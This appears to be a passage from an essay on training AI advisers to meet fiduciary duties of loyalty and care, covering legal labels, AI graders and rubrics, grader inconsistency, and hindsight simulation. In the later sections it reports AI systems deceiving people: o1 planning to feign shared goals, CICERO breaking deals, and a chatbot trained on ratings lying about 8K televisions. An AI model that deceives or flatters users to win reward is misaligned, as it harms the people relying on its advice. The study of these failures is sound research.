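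The labels may not all need to change. SB 21 altered the test that courts use, but an overpriced warehouse still costs the other shareholders as much as it did before. A developer who wants a model to predict lawsuits would relabel the purchase "not liable", while for one who wants a model to look after shareholders, it is still a bad example. But a developer who kept the old label because it seemed fairer would be overruling the legislature, and Nay argues for using law partly because it has democratic backing.

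### Learning reasons as well as outcomes

So far the developer has treated each opinion as a set of facts with a label. Supporters of training on law can reply that opinions consist mostly of reasons, and that a language model can learn from them as a law student does. Nay also regards public law as a continually updated source of values.

The reply is persuasive on several points. A model that has learned why judges apply the business judgment rule can explain that a board escaped liability even though it did not do well. It can be given SB 21 and asked what changes. It can also apply Sitkoff's test to a new situation by working out what the two sides would have agreed to beforehand.

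Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett go further in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). (This is not the Casey who wrote *Amoral Machines*.) They predict that lawmakers will state a general goal and machines will translate it into micro-directives, which are precise instructions for each person in each situation. A driver, for instance, could receive a speed limit adjusted to current weather and traffic. It would be as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the circumstances as a standard, and the driver would have it before acting.

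If they are right, Kaplow's choice between working out the law's content before people act and working it out afterwards largely disappears. An adviser model could check each recommendation against a predicted court ruling, at almost no cost, while the client waits.

But predicting liability depends on courts continuing to decide cases. If every adviser follows the predictions, few disputes will arise where the predictions are clear, and the decisions behind them will grow old. A prediction of liability also reflects the standard of review that courts apply. A board that asked for a prediction about the $50 million offer would learn that it could accept without being held liable. To recommend looking for other buyers, the system would need a goal other than avoiding liability, and somebody would have to choose that goal.

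### An assistant paid to recommend products

A hypothetical conflict that courts have not yet considered is a useful test of these claims. The maker of a free shopping assistant advertises it as an independent expert, and a user asks it which hearing aid to buy for her father.

In the easy version, one manufacturer pays the assistant's maker $40 for each sale. This differs from the retired client's case only in the product, so any model that has learned about hidden commissions should identify the payment as something the user needs to know about.

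In the harder version, manufacturers pay a monthly fee for the assistant to consider their products, rather than a commission on each sale, and the assistant honestly picks the best of those products. The most suitable hearing aid comes from a company that has not paid. A classifier that has learned to detect a commission on the recommended product will detect none and may output "no breach".

A model that has learned the reasons has more information to use, but those reasons support different conclusions. An adviser who secretly considered only the funds of companies that paid him would have a conflict of interest. A shop is also paid by its suppliers and recommends only what it stocks, but customers understand that and the shop normally owes them no fiduciary duty. The assistant's advertising makes it look more like the adviser in *Burdett*, who had presented himself as an expert, than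 like a shop. The user would also probably have objected if she had known about the fees, which counts against the assistant on Sitkoff's test.

A developer can check whether a model follows these reasons by changing one fact at a time. Replacing the hearing aid with a toaster should not change the model's answer about whether the maker has a conflict. Clearly telling the user about the monthly fees and the missing brands should greatly affect its answer about whether she has been treated loyally. A model that reacted strongly to the toaster but not to the disclosure would be relying on the wrong features, and the developer could discover this without a court.

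No such test can establish whether one sentence about fees, in terms the user accepted six months earlier, is enough. Two well-trained models might put the chance of a breach at 70 per cent and 30 per cent, and there would be no decision to compare them with. A court that heard the case would settle the point for later cases too. If the developer settles it, the answer binds nobody and may stay hidden in the model's weights. The assistant could then act on it in ten million conversations before anyone sues.

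The assistant can often avoid the question by saying in its answer that it normally considers only brands that pay, and mentioning the better hearing aid from the company that does not. That would be loyal on any plausible reading of the duty, so the developer can train the behaviour without knowing exactly what a court would require. The developer would lose some fee income, since manufacturers would have less reason to pay.

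## Replacing the court with an AI grader

The maker of the shopping assistant can't ask a court in advance whether one sentence about monthly fees is enough, but it can use another model as a grader. The grader compares what the assistant told the user with a written standard of loyalty and produces a score, which is used as the reward in training.

### Building the grader

For the adviser model, the procedure could look like this:

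1. The developer writes a rubric, which is a list of questions that the grader has to answer about each response.
2. A model invents thousands of clients and conflicts of interest. Each case comes with a file that lists the client's needs, the available funds and what each fund pays the brokerage.
3. The adviser model answers each client several times.
4. The grader reads the file, the conversation and the rubric, writes down its reasons and scores each answer.
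5. The training program makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.
6. Experts check a sample of the grades, and the developer rewrites any question that the grader keeps getting wrong.

A rubric can give bad advice the same score as good advice. Suppose the grader gives an answer one point for stating the adviser's commission in dollars, one for mentioning the cheaper fund, and one for making a recommendation that suits the client. One answer explains the $5,000 commission and mentions the cheaper fund, but talks the client into the expensive one. It earns the first two points. Another answer recommends the cheaper fund and doesn't mention commissions, because that fund pays none. It earns the last two points, so training doesn't favor it over the first. The developer could fix this by giving 0 to any answer with an unsuitable recommendation, and by scoring commission disclosure only when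 the recommended fund pays a commission.

Some of the hardest choices come before the rubric. Benthall and Shekman turn them into six groups of questions for anyone designing or auditing a fiduciary system:

- Context: which sector does the system work in, and what rules apply there?
- Identification: who are the principals, and do some take priority over others?
- Assessment: how does the designer find out what is in their interests?
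- Aggregation: what happens when the principals' interests conflict?
- Loyalty: does the system pursue those interests?
- Care: how much prudence does this setting require?

Identification matters because many people may use a system that owes loyalty to only some of them. In a hospital, the principals would be the patients, even though the staff operate the system. Assessment is difficult because what people choose isn't always good for them. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social network, Zmeta, whose lawyers argue that time spent on the site shows what users want. A court might reply that a prudent designer would have read the research on addiction. Benthall and Shekman also advise against updating the measure of users' interests while the system is running, because it could learn to influence that measure. If the adviser model learned its clients' interests from their star ratings, it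 could improve its score by encouraging clients to want whatever it was selling.

They call their rubric "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for complying with the law. A court can still review the system's conduct afterwards under the general duties of loyalty and care, unless legislators create a safe harbour, meaning a list of precautions that guarantees compliance.

### Written principles in current training

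AI companies already train models on written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. It then uses those principles to compare pairs of answers, and the comparisons supply the reward. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, teaches a model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Other developers give the grader a list of criteria for each task, much like the 10-point score that Lee and colleagues used for Korean judgments. A developer could use any of these methods to train a model on fiduciary duties.

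*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) says that the main approaches companies now use train AI systems to follow users' instructions, advance developers' interests and avoid harm. Advancing developers' interests can conflict with loyalty, because a fiduciary may not advance a third party's interests at the principal's expense.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, sets out a "chain of command" in which instructions from the business that deploys the model outrank the user's. If the brokerage told the model to recommend a partner's fund first, the model would have to do so unless another rule forbade it. This ranking resembles an employee's duty to an employer more than an adviser's duty to a client. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude lets a business restrict what Claude does for users,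 but not turn it against their basic interests. That protects users from the worst betrayals, but a fiduciary must do more than avoid working against the client.

Principles can also be too vague to grade with. Kolt and colleagues note that the guidance on a principle such as "uphold fairness" consists of a few short scenarios. Claude's original constitution drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. It gave limited guidance on what to do when its values conflicted, a gap the revised version is meant to fill. Kolt and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that borrowed methods from lawyers and government agencies to make such principles less ambiguous.

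### The case for a legal rubric

Fiduciary law could supply some of the missing detail. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) describes the law as a coach as well as an umpire, because it guides conduct in addition to judging it afterward. In Boeglin's example, an AI assistant could book a hotel room that pays its developer a higher commission but suits the user less well. The assistant would learn from agency law that the user is its principal and that the commission is no reason to choose the room.

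Boeglin also notes that reinforcement learning works only if graders reward the right behaviour, so they must be chosen and trained carefully. He is writing about human graders, but the same is true of AI graders. If ten graders each follow their own idea of loyalty, the adviser model learns a blend of all ten. Law gives graders a shared standard, with statutes that state principles, cases that apply them to facts, and accepted ways of arguing from old cases to new ones.

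Kolt and colleagues add that real disputes have tested legal rules over a long time, while companies' written principles contain few concrete applications. Kolt and colleagues use fiduciary law as one of their blueprints. An assistant entrusted with a user's money should stay within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when an instruction is unclear. A grader can check all of this if the rubric specifies what the user authorised.

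Like Nay, they argue that law has public legitimacy, which company policies lack. This seems less convincing once the developer has turned the law into a rubric. Courts and legislatures created the duty of loyalty, but the developer decides which cases to use, condenses them into a dozen questions and chooses the grader. Kolt and colleagues recognise part of the problem and want outsiders to have access to the principles and legal data that developers use.

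They present legal compliance as a minimum, so a developer can set a higher standard, such as always mentioning the better hearing aid.

### Whether a model judges consistently

A grader is useful only if it gives similar answers similar scores. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein tested the related idea that judges could ask language models what legal texts mean. They repeated other people's experiments and changed details that should not have affected the answer.

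One experiment concerned a prenuptial agreement under which the length of the marriage depended on when a spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman found that an OpenAI model favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1. By the time Grimmelmann and colleagues checked, that model was no longer available, and a later version favoured the first filing by more than 2 to 1.

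The wording of the answer also affected which filing the later model named. It was twice as likely to write "first" as "second" when its sentence began with "the … filing", but five times as likely to write "second" as "first" when the sentence began with "the date of the … filing".

Grimmelmann and colleagues then made the question multiple choice and swapped the order of the options. The table shows how likely each model was to choose option A.

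| Model | A is the first filing | A is the second filing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 91% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96% | 94% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet chose option A whatever it stood for. The larger Claude 3 Opus preferred the second filing in both orders, so its answer depended on the content. GPT-4 Turbo was less sensitive to the order but was sensitive to names. It immediately chose the second filing 18 per cent of the time when Jennie had filed and Mark was paying, and 49 per cent of the time when the names were swapped.

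Asking a grader to give reasons before a score may not solve this. The American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether it covers installing an in-ground trampoline. ChatGPT answered yes. When Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5, it answered no. They traced the difference to small, random variations in the wording of the model's first answer. If that answer included the phrase "ordinary meaning", for example, the ratio of yes to no on the trampoline fell by about 30 per cent. The wording of a grader's reasons could affect its score in the same way, although reasoning before answering often makes models more accurate.

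These results concern the meaning of words in contracts and insurance policies, and they come from models well behind current ones, so they don't establish how often a modern grader would misjudge a hidden commission. But Grimmelmann and colleagues give a reason to expect inconsistent judgments in close cases. When two answers are both reasonable, meaning does little to predict which is more likely to appear in a text, so the model relies more on features like formatting. A grader would then be fairly consistent about an adviser who concealed a commission, but less consistent about one who mentioned "standard charges".

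A developer can reduce some of these effects. Suppose a grader picks a loyal answer over a disloyal one 95 per cent of the time when the loyal answer comes first and 25 per cent of the time when it comes second. If the developer tries both orders, the average is 60 per cent, which removes the advantage of coming first but leaves only a weak signal. The developer can also swap the parties' names and rephrase the rubric, then discard cases where the grade changes.

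Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If three graders are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is right only 80 per cent of the time. The two models that always chose A gave the same answers, but not because they had understood the agreement.

Even a perfectly consistent grader may measure the wrong thing, such as how honest an adviser sounds. To check for this, the developer has to compare the grader's output with the judgments of people who know fiduciary law. Nay's experiment can't replace that comparison, because a model extracted its labels and got some of them wrong.

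Grimmelmann and colleagues also object that a model can write a persuasive opinion without doing the legal reasoning that makes a judgment legitimate. This matters less for a training grader, because its grades don't bind anyone. Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that models are good at tasks such as programming, where the text is valued for what it does, and a developer can value a grade in the same way, for its effect on the adviser model. But their warning about persuasive text also applies to the adviser's answers. If the grader rewards careful-sounding language, training will produce more of it, whether or not the advice improves.

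### Tests of models with conflicting interests

Kolt and colleagues point out that most legal evaluations measure how well models perform legal tasks, and few measure whether models obey the law while doing something else. Liu's negotiation scenarios are closer to what a developer needs because they test whether a model breaches its duties while making a deal.

Some conflicts come from the model's instructions. Boeglin describes a test that OpenAI reported in 2024, before releasing its o1 model. Researchers told the model to maximise economic growth "at all cost", then had it submit a proposal to a fictional urban planner who cared most about sustainability. The model planned to appear to share the planner's goals so that he would choose it and it could then pursue growth. The brokerage could create a similar conflict by telling the adviser model to maximise sales and then having it advise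 a client who trusts it.

Other conflicts come from training. Meta trained its CICERO system to be honest, but also to play Diplomacy, a board game in which betraying an ally can help a player win. A study that Boeglin quotes found that CICERO planned deceptions and broke deals. Training an adviser model on a reward that combined a loyalty grade with sales figures would create the same kind of conflict.

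Training a model only to satisfy its users can make it act against their interests. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see a table of three products' prices and features, but simulated customers had to ask it for that information. The researchers first trained it on ratings that the customers gave at the end of the conversation. As training continued, the ratings rose, but the customers' purchases suited them less and less. In one example, a customer required 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had it when neither did.

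### Letting the grader see what happened next

Liang and colleagues fixed much of this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which postpones the rating. The chatbot advises a simulated customer, who decides what to buy. Another model, called the world model, then simulates the result, for instance that the television lacks 8K resolution. The customer rates the chatbot only after learning this, and training uses that rating.

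The difference lies in whose beliefs determine the grade:

immediate grade = expected benefit, given what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight grade = expected benefit, given what the world model predicts

The chatbot can influence the first by making the customer too optimistic. It can't influence the second this way if the developer keeps the conversation out of the prompt the world model uses to predict the result.

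Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of those on sale has it. Buying a television that meets the requirement is worth 1, buying one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely says a television has 8K and the customer buys it, 90 per cent convinced, the immediate grade is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot tells the truth and the customer buys nothing, the grade is 0, so training on immediate grades favours the lie. If the grade is given with hindsight, the lie scores −1 and the truth still scores 0.

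The world model doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly gave the television a 20 per cent chance of having 8K resolution, the lie would score −0.6 on average, still worse than the truth. But if it put the chance above 50 per cent, the lie would score better than the truth. A chatbot could therefore learn to recommend a brand that the world model consistently overrates, even though the chatbot can't cause the error.

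The experiments used small models as chatbots and a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, as both the customer and the world model. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training on each type of advice. They also recruited 200 people online to shop with the help of one of two chatbots, in ten scenarios with prewritten replies. The benefit was −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement and 0 if the person bought nothing. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

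| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differed, so a company that relied on them could not have told which chatbot was misleading people. The other three measures clearly favoured the chatbot trained with hindsight. Hindsight training on shopping also made a model somewhat more truthful outside shopping. Its average score on one set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

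The method recovers an important benefit of judging fiduciaries after the event. The retired client may be delighted with the adviser at first and learn about the commission years later. A simulation can give the client this information before the grade affects training, without anyone losing money first.

Whether the grade reflects a breach depends on what the client is shown. A client who sees only the final balance cannot know that it would have been $2,000 higher in the cheaper fund. If the commission fund did well, the client might have no loss and give top marks to an adviser who would still owe the $5,000 in court. To catch the breach, the developer would also have to show the client the commission and the alternative fund. Liang and colleagues tested a version with complete information, which they call oracle hindsight, but that information covered only the products, not the seller's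 interests.

Hindsight bias is also a problem for judgments about care, but a simulation has an advantage over a court because it can produce many futures. Suppose the adviser puts a client's $100,000 into one company. The investment doubles in 30 per cent of simulated futures and loses 80 per cent of its value in the rest. A mixed portfolio gains 20 per cent in 60 per cent of futures and loses 10 per cent in the rest. A grader given only one future would score the single company higher about 30 per cent of the time. Averaged over many futures, the client ends up with $74,000 from the single company and $108,000 from the portfolio.

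These averages are only as reliable as the simulation. Liang and colleagues say their method may need adapting for complex processes with many stages, and a pension invested for 20 years is much harder to simulate than a television's resolution.

### Grader and court compared

A developer can imitate more of a court than its final judgment. The table compares what a developer can feasibly imitate with what only a legal system provides.

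| Feature of a court | What a developer can build | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the party judged | Tests by outside auditors | Power to inspect a developer that refuses |
| Opposing advocates | A debate between two models | An advocate whom the client chooses |
| Evidence beyond the transcript | Links to payment records | Orders to produce documents, and penalties for destroying them |
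| A complaint by the person harmed | A complaints process, and surveys of informed clients | A right to a hearing |
| Published reasons | Publication of the rubric and sample grades | Assurance that the reasons led to the grade |
| Appeal | Review by human experts | A ruling that binds the developer |
| Compensation | Voluntary refunds | An order to pay |

An AI grader is hard to make independent because the developer chooses it and can replace it if the results are inconvenient. The grader may even be a copy of the model it grades, with the same blind spots. Outside auditors would help. Kolt and colleagues propose that independent testers examine systems before and after release, and that outsiders have a right to see the principles and standing instructions in actual use. They also suggest that a system might need a certificate before deployment for risky uses. They write that the main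 American and European regulations lack most of these mechanisms. Without such mechanisms, an auditor sees only what the developer decides to show, and probably depends on the developer for its fee.

Opposing advocates are easier to imitate. In a debate, one model argues that the adviser was disloyal, another defends the adviser, and the grader decides after reading both. The first model is rewarded when it wins, so it has to look for problems that a grader reading alone might miss, such as a cheaper fund that is listed in the file but that the adviser never mentioned. Software can check that both sides quote the file accurately. But neither side can find evidence that isn't in the file, and the more skilful debater may persuade the grader of something false. A developer should therefore test debates on planted conflicts, where it knows the right answer, before relying on them elsewhere.

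A complaints button would mostly collect complaints from clients who already suspect something. The brokerage could learn more by writing to a random 1 per cent of clients one month after they invest. It would tell them what it earned and which cheaper funds were available, and ask whether they would still have agreed to the investment. But the letter would also alert clients to possible claims, so the brokerage has a reason not to send it.

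Kolt and colleagues value published reasons because they let other people scrutinise a decision. If a developer published its rubric and a sample of graded cases, lawyers and rival companies could point out mistakes. The grader could also look up its earlier decisions, as judges consult precedents, and critics could check whether it treated similar cases alike. But the grader's written reasons may not be what produced the grade, whereas an appeal court can overturn a judgment that the judge's reasons don't support.

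For appeals, the developer could send some grades to human experts. If the grader scored 100,000 conversations and experts spent 15 minutes reviewing each of 1,000 of them, they would need 250 hours. Half the sample could come from cases where graders disagree, and the other half should be random, because a grader can be confidently wrong. When the experts overturn a grade, the developer can correct the rubric and regrade every similar conversation overnight, whereas courts don't normally reopen all their old cases when they change a rule. But the developer can ignore the experts' decisions, for example if it finds their standard too expensive.

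Training cannot reproduce compensation at all. A score of −1 may protect the next client, but the retired client is still $2,000 worse off and the brokerage still has its $5,000. Kolt and colleagues say that training AI systems to follow the law is no substitute for holding the people behind them liable. The brokerage could promise in its terms to hand over the commission whenever its own grader finds a breach. If it then refused to pay, the client would need a court to enforce the promise.
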